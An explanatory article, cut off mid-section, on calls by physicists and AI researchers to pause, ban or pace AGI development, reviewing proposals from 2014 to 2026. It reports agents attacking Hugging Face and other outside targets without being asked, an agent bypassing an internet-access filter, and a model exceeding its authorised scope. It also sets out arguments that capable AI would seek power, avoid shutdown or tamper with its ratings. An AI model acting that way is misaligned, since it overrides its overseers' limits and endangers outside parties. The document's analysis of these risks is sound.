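# Arguments by physicists and AI researchers against building AGI now, and their calls for a pause

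## Who has called for restraint, and why physicists are among them

Since 2014 a number of physicists and AI researchers have argued that people should delay, limit or never build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. Some of them object only to superintelligence, AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The best known are the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their requests have ranged from more safety research, which Hawking and his co-authors wanted in 2014, to a ban on superintelligence, which others wanted by 2025. They all worry about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, redirect or stop the AI systems that matter.

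### How engineers make present AI systems

Much of this worry starts from the way engineers build AI. A conventional program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines an AI system as one that learns from data or experience to perform tasks without explicit instructions. Almost all prominent systems today are neural networks, mathematical structures whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. A training process finds these weights, rather than a person entering them by hand.

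During training, a language model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next word. A score called the "loss" measures its error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that really came next. If the model gave that word a probability of 2%, the loss is about 3.9; if it gave it 50%, the loss is about 0.7. The training software then adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers usually add further rounds in which the system gets a higher score for answers that people prefer or for tasks that it completes. No one writes down at any point how the finished system should answer a legal question or look for a bug.

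Developers choose the score, and the training process finds some way of doing well on it. Aguirre concludes that developers cannot reliably determine what a system will do to reach its objectives. He also says they learn little by looking inside, since understanding the weights is about as hard as discerning thoughts by peering into a brain. This creates the problem of alignment, which is getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. To correct a trained network, developers mostly have to train it more and test it again, whereas a programmer can find and change the faulty line in an ordinary program.

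Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. Researchers have measured regularities, called scaling laws, that connect compute to capability. These laws are one reason companies spend so heavily on chips, and they are why Aguirre wants governments to cap compute.

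Aguirre considers "human-level AI", the usual definition of AGI, too vague because it doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities. His own definition requires high autonomy, generality and intelligence together, each at or above the level of top humans, which is a stricter standard than the one given above. In March 2025 he wrote that autonomy was lagging. In September 2026 CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reported that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, were already operating autonomously and in collaboration, and cited an OpenAI model that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Scientists still disagree about how far away AGI is. Tegmark told CBS News that "we're getting so close to being outsmarted", while Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told the same reporters that today's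 systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. The case for restraint requires that AGI is possible and could arrive before anyone knows how to control it, but not that Tegmark is right about the date.

### Early warnings: Turing, Wiener and Good

The worry is much older than the technology. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, gave a talk on the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) reasoned that thinking machines, once they existed, would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die and could grow cleverer by talking to one another. Eventually, he concluded, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* also quotes him calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote".

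Tegmark, who often cites Turing, attaches a demand to this view that Turing did not make. In *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, an October 2025 radio interview on The World, he reasonably paraphrases Turing's view as a claim about the "default outcome" of building superintelligent machines, then adds his own question about why anyone would build them.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He drew on checkers programs of the late 1950s, which used records of past games to adjust how much weight they gave to factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play these programs could clearly beat the person who had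 programmed them. He took this to refute the comforting idea that a machine can produce only what somebody put into it.

Wiener then argued that machines may act too fast for people to correct them. People may in principle be able to understand any machine they make, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task, when criticism is useless. A switch doesn't solve this, because the operator also has to know when to use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a military that trains a learning machine on war games and lets it decide when to push the button. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may sacrifice the country's survival to win on points.

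Wiener concluded that where people cannot interfere in time, they need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Decades later, AI researchers named this the alignment problem. Wiener also doubted that a machine could be both completely intelligent and completely obedient, and compared its owner to a Roman master whose slave was a Greek philosopher. He came closest of the three early writers to asking for restraint, because he ended by calling it naive to assume that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

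Unlike the others in this section, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued for haste, although later writers regularly list him among those who warned of danger. He introduced the "ultraintelligent machine", which could surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, and the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which such machines design still better ones. The abstract of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." His warning was that the machine would be the last invention people ever need to make only if it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good also thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, as Vernor Vinge quotes him in the essay *Technological Singularity*. He was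 wrong about the date, which is a reason to be wary of confident dates today, but that error doesn't affect his warning about control.

### The 2014 article

The British newspaper *The Independent* published the first prominent joint appeal on 1 May 2014. Three of the four authors were physicists. Stephen Hawking worked on quantum gravity at Cambridge, Max Tegmark was a professor of physics at MIT, and his MIT colleague Frank Wilczek had won a Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force. The fourth, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, is a co-author of a standard textbook on AI.

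Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) used the release of the science-fiction film *Transcendence* to warn that dismissing highly intelligent machines as fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". Their evidence of progress looks modest now: self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the digital assistants on phones. Their argument rested mainly on the premise that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged so that they compute better than the particles in a human brain. If so, machines could surpass human intelligence and repeatedly improve their own design, as Good had said. They imagined such machines outsmarting financial markets, manipulating human leaders and developing weapons that people could not understand. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled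 at all".

The premise supports less than the article's tone suggests. It implies that superhuman AI is possible in principle, which few researchers dispute, but not when it might be built or that it would act against people. The four authors relied instead on the size of the stakes and on an analogy. If a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, humanity would probably not just reply that it would leave the lights on, yet this was "more or less" how it was treating AI.

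Their requests were mild. They complained that little serious research on the risks went on outside a few non-profit institutes, and urged everyone to consider how to improve the odds. They proposed no halt and no law, and the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) accurately announced the article as a call for more research. The alien analogy suits this mildness because it treats the arrival as settled and leaves only the preparations open. Tegmark still used the comparison in 2025, but by then he was likening the building of superintelligence to letting the aliens invade, which people could refuse to do. That change accounts for much of the difference between the 2014 article and the later calls.

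### How physicists came to be involved

Organisations are a large part of why physicists are among those calling for restraint. The astrophysicist Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century*, a book on threats to civilisation, in 2003. He later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on its advisory board.

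Tallinn was also one of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the non-profit behind several of the later calls. The other four were Tegmark, Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark, according to EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. Aguirre and Tegmark are both cosmologists. FLI held its launch event at MIT in May 2014, the same month as the newspaper article, and Wilczek spoke on the panel, according to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). Physicists still lead FLI, and its *Our people* page lists Aguirre as president and chief executive and Tegmark as chair.

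Physicists made nuclear weapons possible, and some have campaigned against them ever since. The Future of Life Institute took up that cause alongside AI. According to its *Our history*, it mobilised 3,700 scientists, including 30 Nobel laureates, in support of the 2017 United Nations treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. People who have worked for such a treaty will find it natural to ask whether governments could agree on limits for AI too.

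The technology itself also draws on physics. In October 2024 John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that enabled machine learning with neural networks. Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* notes that Hopfield began as a condensed-matter physicist, who studied how large numbers of atoms behave together. His best-known contribution, the Hopfield network, stores memories in simple connected units. Given part of a pattern, the units switch on and off until the network settles into the nearest stored pattern, much as a physical system settles into a state of low energy. Physics Today's *Leaders in artificial neural network development share 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) traces the laureates' inspiration to neuroscience and the physics of atomic spins.

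Hopfield, then 91, voiced alarm about AI on the day his Nobel Prize was announced. Speaking by video from England to a gathering at Princeton, he said that as a physicist he was "very unnerved by something which has no control", and that he did not understand AI well enough to know its limits, as CGTN's *Nobel-winning physicist 'unnerved' by AI technology he helped create* (2024) reported. Drawing on his own field, he argued that someone can know the parts of a system, and how they behave together at first, without knowing how they will behave once all the interactions are present. Something unwanted may be hidden in that later behavior. His example was ice-nine, a fictional crystal in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that is developed to help soldiers cross mud but ends up freezing the oceans.

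This is a respectable argument from ignorance. Hopfield described no mechanism by which AI would do harm and said only that nobody could rule out an unwelcome surprise. He wanted the field to treat understanding as an essential need. Princeton University's *Princeton's John Hopfield receives Nobel Prize in physics* (2024) adds that he compared AI with gene editing a few decades ago, when he worked with other scientists to draw ethical guardrails around it. He had gone further in March 2023, when he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause.

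People with ties to physics bring different expertise to this debate. Hawking, Wilczek, Tegmark and Aguirre made their careers in physics, although Tegmark now researches AI at MIT. Hinton is a computer scientist who won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and his warnings draw on decades of work with neural networks. On the day of the prize, he told reporters that there are "very few examples of more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent things", and he wanted governments to force large companies to provide computing facilities for safety research. Dario Amodei trained as a physicist but speaks as chief executive of Anthropic, which builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Executives like him see systems before they are released, but they also have a financial stake in what governments decide. Physicists have the most authority on whether superhuman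 machines are possible and on how poorly people can predict complex systems. Hinton, Bengio and Russell are better sources than Hawking was on what training does to a network.

### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

In May 2023 many of these people signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it short to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to show how many already shared that concern.

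Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei, who each led a company that was trying to build AGI. Other signatories include Russell and his textbook co-author, Peter Norvig; Bill Gates; the Chinese researchers Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng; and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

The list of signatories shows that some people in the field also fear extinction from AI, but it is weak evidence for anything more specific. A signatory could think the risk was 1% or 50%, and could favour a treaty, a pause or a bigger budget for safety research. Altman and Amodei, for example, both signed and continued to develop AI.

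### The main calls, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause on training runs larger than that of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.
- May 2023: Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies sign the Center for AI Safety statement on extinction risk.
- June 2024: The Future of Life Institute updates its position on AI, which covers extreme risk, concentration of power and pausing advanced AI.
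- March 2025: Aguirre proposes that governments close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence, partly through hard caps on compute.
- October 2025: Nobel laureates and public figures sign the Statement on Superintelligence, which The World describes as a call for a ban until experts agree that developers can proceed safely.
- March 2026: Trade unions, religious groups and the Future of Life Institute endorse *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on keeping humans in charge of AI.
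- July 2026: In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.
- September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce plans for a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, CBS News reports.
- October 2026: Hinton, Bengio, Russell and 460 other experts ask developers to keep AI models with hacking abilities off outside networks by default, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*.
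- November 2026: Representative Yassamin Ansari urges Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence after a warning from Meta's chief AI officer, as told in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

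## Pause, prohibition and pacing: what the calls ask for

The calls for restraint ask for three different things, though newspapers tend to report them as one. The three differ in practice mostly in how they end. A pause halts some AI development for a stated time, such as six months. A prohibition is a ban that lasts until stated conditions hold, so whoever judges whether they hold has a great deal of power. Pacing is deliberate control over the speed of frontier AI development. Companies can keep training models throughout, and the argument is over how fast.

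### Six months in 2023

The best-known request for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange that quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make complying systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

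FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Kahn (2023) reported the first count of signatories on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and the total later reached 31,810. The early lists were unreliable because the letter leaked before its release date and some people maliciously added names that did not belong.

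No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a pause. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. The institute did point to some momentum. Within days, UNESCO had urged governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI, and an American policy group had asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases.

The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" is hard to apply because nobody can measure a system's power before training it. The Future of Life Institute answered that most researchers accept a training run's total compute as a good proxy, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not name one. Compute also becomes a less reliable proxy over time, because better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations. This would be a serious problem for a longer ban, though hardly for a six-month pause.

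A deeper problem with the six-month length is that it doesn't follow from the letter's own condition for developing powerful AI. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* said that people should develop such systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, which implies a prohibition until that condition is met. It then asked for six months without explaining why anyone should expect this confidence in that time. The letter is therefore open to Aaronson's complaint in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, where he asked that any shutdown at least have a coherent reason, even though many of the signatories were his friends and colleagues.

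The institute defended the pause's length by telling critics that six months is too short for other countries to catch up, but it also told them that the governance measures in the letter would take longer than that. It mainly hoped that racing companies would stop for long enough to agree on how to proceed, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the competitive pressure on each. That seems a reasonable aim for a short pause, but it is much less ambitious than safety beyond a reasonable doubt.

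Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, who helped found the Google Brain research team, argued in a public discussion in April 2023 that the six-month pause would do harm by delaying useful work. They wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone. FLI said the request affected only a very small number of developers. That reduces the harm LeCun and Ng feared but doesn't remove it, because many applications depend on those developers' models. No model trained in 2023 caused a catastrophe, which supports LeCun and Ng's view of those six months. The signatories could fairly reply that they wanted rules in place before dangerous models arrived.

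Other critics objected to the letter's picture of AI. To support its claim that AI poses profound risks, the letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harm to what people and corporations already do with automated systems. The four wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

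FLI replied that it was also deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and effects on workers, that it had supported measures including the European Union's AI Act, and that one concern does not exclude the other. This answers the accusation of indifference, but not the more specific point that the letter's main request, a pause, would have done nothing about systems already in use. FLI had stressed that the pause would not affect products already on the market.

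### Bans that wait for a condition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none but too short to prepare for the danger. He argued that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its 2023 level, and that making superhuman AI safe, only in the sense that it does not kill everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long. Engineers in other fields can learn from their failures, but he expected the first failure with superhuman AI to kill everyone.

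Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. His proposal included a ceiling on training compute that would fall over time, since a fixed ceiling would allow more capable models as algorithms improve. He also wanted states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of a nuclear exchange. After critics accused him of proposing nuclear strikes, he explained that he meant conventional attacks, which countries should be ready to carry out even if the data centre's owner threatened nuclear retaliation.

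Yudkowsky's proposal is a prohibition rather than a pause, because it would end only when somebody solved the safety problem, though he gave no test for that either. It also depends heavily on his near-certainty that superhuman AI built under present conditions would kill everyone. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could still favour a long halt but would find it much harder to justify risking nuclear war to enforce one. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the proposal.

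In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement that a much broader group of people signed. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support it, which the Statement calls "buy-in". There is no time limit. The prohibition would not affect present systems, and on a plain reading it would even permit AGI that only matches capable humans.

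The Statement and FLI's announcement of it define superintelligence differently. The Statement describes it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the announcement, requires only that it outperform all humans at "most" of them. A system that outperformed everyone at two thirds of cognitive tasks would fall under the ban only by the announcement's definition.

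Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wilczek signed the Statement, as did Prince Harry and the retired admiral Mike Mullen. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed too. The Statement's page later showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Another FLI page has shown 134,015, so the exact total is uncertain.

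Russell said that the superintelligence statement he had signed would simply make developers take sufficient precautions with a technology that they themselves think could well cause human extinction. He said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and FLI's newsletter used the word "ban", and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* used "moratorium".

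Russell has a point about the first condition. Regulators keep a new medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe enough, and few people would call that a ban on medicine. The second condition goes further, because the public could still refuse a system whose safety nobody doubted. Russell's description is also hard to reconcile with Tegmark's statement in the same announcement that "experts want to ban it".

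The Statement does not specify who would establish the scientific consensus or how much agreement it would require. A survey of researchers would need a cut-off, perhaps two thirds or nine tenths, and a rule about whose answers count. Many of the people who know frontier systems best work for the companies that build them and stand to gain if the ban is lifted. If an appointed panel decided instead, the dispute would be over who appoints it. Researchers still disagree about how close AGI is, so a high cut-off could give a minority of sceptics a veto for decades, while a low one might lift the ban when a third of the field still expected disaster.

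Scientists can test whether a method of control works, but the Statement requires them to agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely. That is partly a prediction about how particular companies and governments will behave, and expertise in machine learning helps only somewhat in making it.

Signatories also seem to disagree about whether anyone could ever meet the condition. Bengio said that scientists must determine how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which implies that they might succeed. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control, and if he is right, the prohibition is permanent. Both could sign because the statement is loosely worded. This vagueness does little harm to FLI's stated aim of creating common knowledge of how many experts and public figures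 oppose a rush to superintelligence, but a regulator could not apply the statement as it stands.

Pollsters can at least try to measure public buy-in. FLI released a national US poll with the Statement. In the poll, 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark's summary, "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", overstates the result. His 95% includes everyone who did not choose the unregulated status quo, and some of them may be happy to see superintelligence built under strict rules.

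The 64% figure is better evidence, although it comes from an organisation campaigning for that answer, measures opposition at one moment and covers one country, while superintelligence would affect all of them. Nobody has said what would count as buy-in if opinion shifted, whether a bare majority in a poll, a vote in a legislature or a referendum, or how many countries would need it. FLI's newsletter cited other US polling in which nearly 70% of voters, and the same share of Republicans, called oversight of AI companies extremely or very important. Voters can want oversight without wanting a prohibition, so that figure is weak evidence on the second condition.

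Sanders and Casar are planning a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They will have to define superintelligence and decide who may end the ban, details that a one-sentence statement can omit.

### Going slower without stopping

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* came from inside the AI companies and asks for less than a pause. It calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. It argues that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that society may therefore need "the option to buy time", and that the tools for doing so do not exist.

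The list has since grown to 1,386 signatories, including Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Some signatories added comments that go beyond the shared text. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it down. Sutskever warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. People who would probably disagree about whether to slow down this year could still agree on such a mild request.

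The word "pacing" has no settled definition, so a politician can support it without revealing which policy they want. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes it to mean managing when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level. The introduction to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* applies it to any intentional slowing of AI development. Under the narrower definition, a government might forbid a certain level of capability for three years and leave everything below it unrestricted, which amounts to a pause for the most advanced systems. Under the broader one, a company that spends an extra month testing each model is pacing.

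Two months later one of the signatories proposed something more definite. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei expects legal obstacles here, for which the companies would need government support.
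3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, with close attention to verifying compliance.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this first step alone, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the access is permanent. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments. Under pacing, companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and the outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

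He said he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

In the same essay, Amodei criticised the pause proposed in 2023, asking what anyone would have done with the extra time. He wrote that models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In his view, studying current models reveals a great deal about what can go wrong.

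This is a good objection to pausing for the sake of alignment research, but it covers only part of what the signatories wanted. They also wanted time to set up new regulators, auditing and tracking of large pools of computing power, and governments could have worked on all of these without more capable models to study. The letter even contained early versions of Amodei's own steps. It called for independent outside experts to audit and oversee the safety protocols, and it quoted with approval OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced developers might agree to limit the growth of compute, which would be a form of pacing.

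Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman agreed the industry needs to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. Musk endorsed the call but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. If Musk is right, companies would release less while their internal systems improved as fast as before, which would do little about accidents during training or testing, like the one that alarmed Amodei.

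The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei wanted companies to set voluntary standards while legislation was under way, because AI is advancing faster than legislatures usually act. He opposed any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies. The article also noted that Anthropic was then preparing to go public.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) was blunter about the alternatives in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that developers can build AI safely, adding that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed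 limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. The speed limits come close to a narrow prohibition, because they are meant to prevent one kind of development altogether.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He also thinks that even the best practices at Anthropic are "woefully inadequate". This limits what the first step can achieve. Evaluators inside a company can find out whether it keeps its commitments, but that helps only if the commitments are strong enough.

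| Call | Kind of restraint | What it would stop | For how long | What would end it | Who backed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter, March 2023 | Pause | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The calendar, with no test for resuming | 31,810 signatories, among them Musk, Bengio and Russell |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | Prohibition | All large training runs worldwide | Indefinitely | A solution to the safety of superhuman AI, with no stated test | Yudkowsky, writing for himself |
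| Future of Life Institute, Statement, October 2025 | Prohibition | Development of superintelligence | No time limit | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | More than 71,000 signatories, among them Hinton, Bengio and Russell |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Preparation for pacing | Nothing yet | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Pacing | Nothing outright, but companies would advance capabilities more slowly | He hopes to gain a year or two | No stated end | Amodei, with support from Altman and Musk |

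### What companies halted in 2026

Companies stopped some of their work in 2026, each by its own decision. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its latest models' reinforcement learning (the later rounds of training in which systems earn scores) for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. After its agents broke into outside organisations during misconfigured tests, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

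OpenAI went further in September. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Soon afterwards, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

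The August measures resembled the 2023 request on a very small scale, since they lasted weeks instead of six months and affected only part of the training. OpenAI's September pause was closer to a prohibition because it had no end date. The company said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition.

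## Loss of control because the system wants something else

Most of the calls for a halt depend on an argument about goals. It starts from Wiener's warning that people must be sure of the purpose they put into a machine. It adds that nobody knows how to be sure, and that a capable machine with the wrong purpose would work against anyone who tried to correct it. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), counts a system as goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome. Saying that a system "wants" something in this sense implies nothing about feelings. The chess program Stockfish behaves this way within a game. It always plays to win, and when a move blocks its plan, it finds another way.

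In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers can build AI systems more capable than people.
2. Nobody knows how to instil a chosen goal in such a system reliably.
3. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to pursue certain instrumental goals, meaning things that help with almost any other aim, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.
4. When its goals conflict with what people want, the more capable side prevails.
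5. So people lose control.

Authors differ in how much confidence they place in these steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out a version with six premises and wrote only that agents with problematic objectives "would plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, express far less doubt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds three explicit premises and two equally important implicit ones in the book, and argues that the book proves "a fair bit less than what it states".

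### Past the human level

Few researchers dispute the first premise, and Hawking and his co-authors gave the physical reason for it in 2014. MIRI goes further and argues that AI would not stay near the level of the best people for long. Its main example is the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without records of human games, surpassed every human player after three days. MIRI also points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that engineers can sometimes give a system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

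Go is a favourable case, though, because it has fixed rules and an exact score, and a program can easily practise against itself millions of times. Running a laboratory or negotiating a treaty offers none of these advantages, so fast progress at Go is weak evidence of fast progress at those tasks. MIRI concedes the related point that a car a hundred times faster would not make a shopping trip a hundred times faster, because of traffic and time spent in the store.

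This objection is about the speed of progress and does not refute the premise. Speed still matters to the rest of the argument, because slow progress would give developers more chances to discover failures in systems too weak to do much damage.

### Why trained goals may differ from intended ones

The second premise rests on how developers train networks. They choose only the score, and the training process finds a network that does well on it. In a *60 Minutes* interview that MIRI quotes, Hinton compared designing the learning algorithm to "designing the principle of evolution".

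Developers may choose a bad target, as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory did. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment. In a failure of inner alignment, the target is good but training leaves the system with some other goal. Suppose that developers reward a model for answers that users rate as helpful. One possible network aims to help the user, and another aims at high ratings. If both give the same answers during training, their scores will not distinguish them. They will behave differently only in a situation that training did not cover, such as one where the model could tamper with the ratings.

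MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem and illustrates it with evolution. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, but the drives it gave them include a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to natural selection rather than to an engineer. They guess that present AI systems are acquiring shallow drives, a bit like a squirrel's, and that a superintelligence would probably inherit a messy set of goals from a stage like this.

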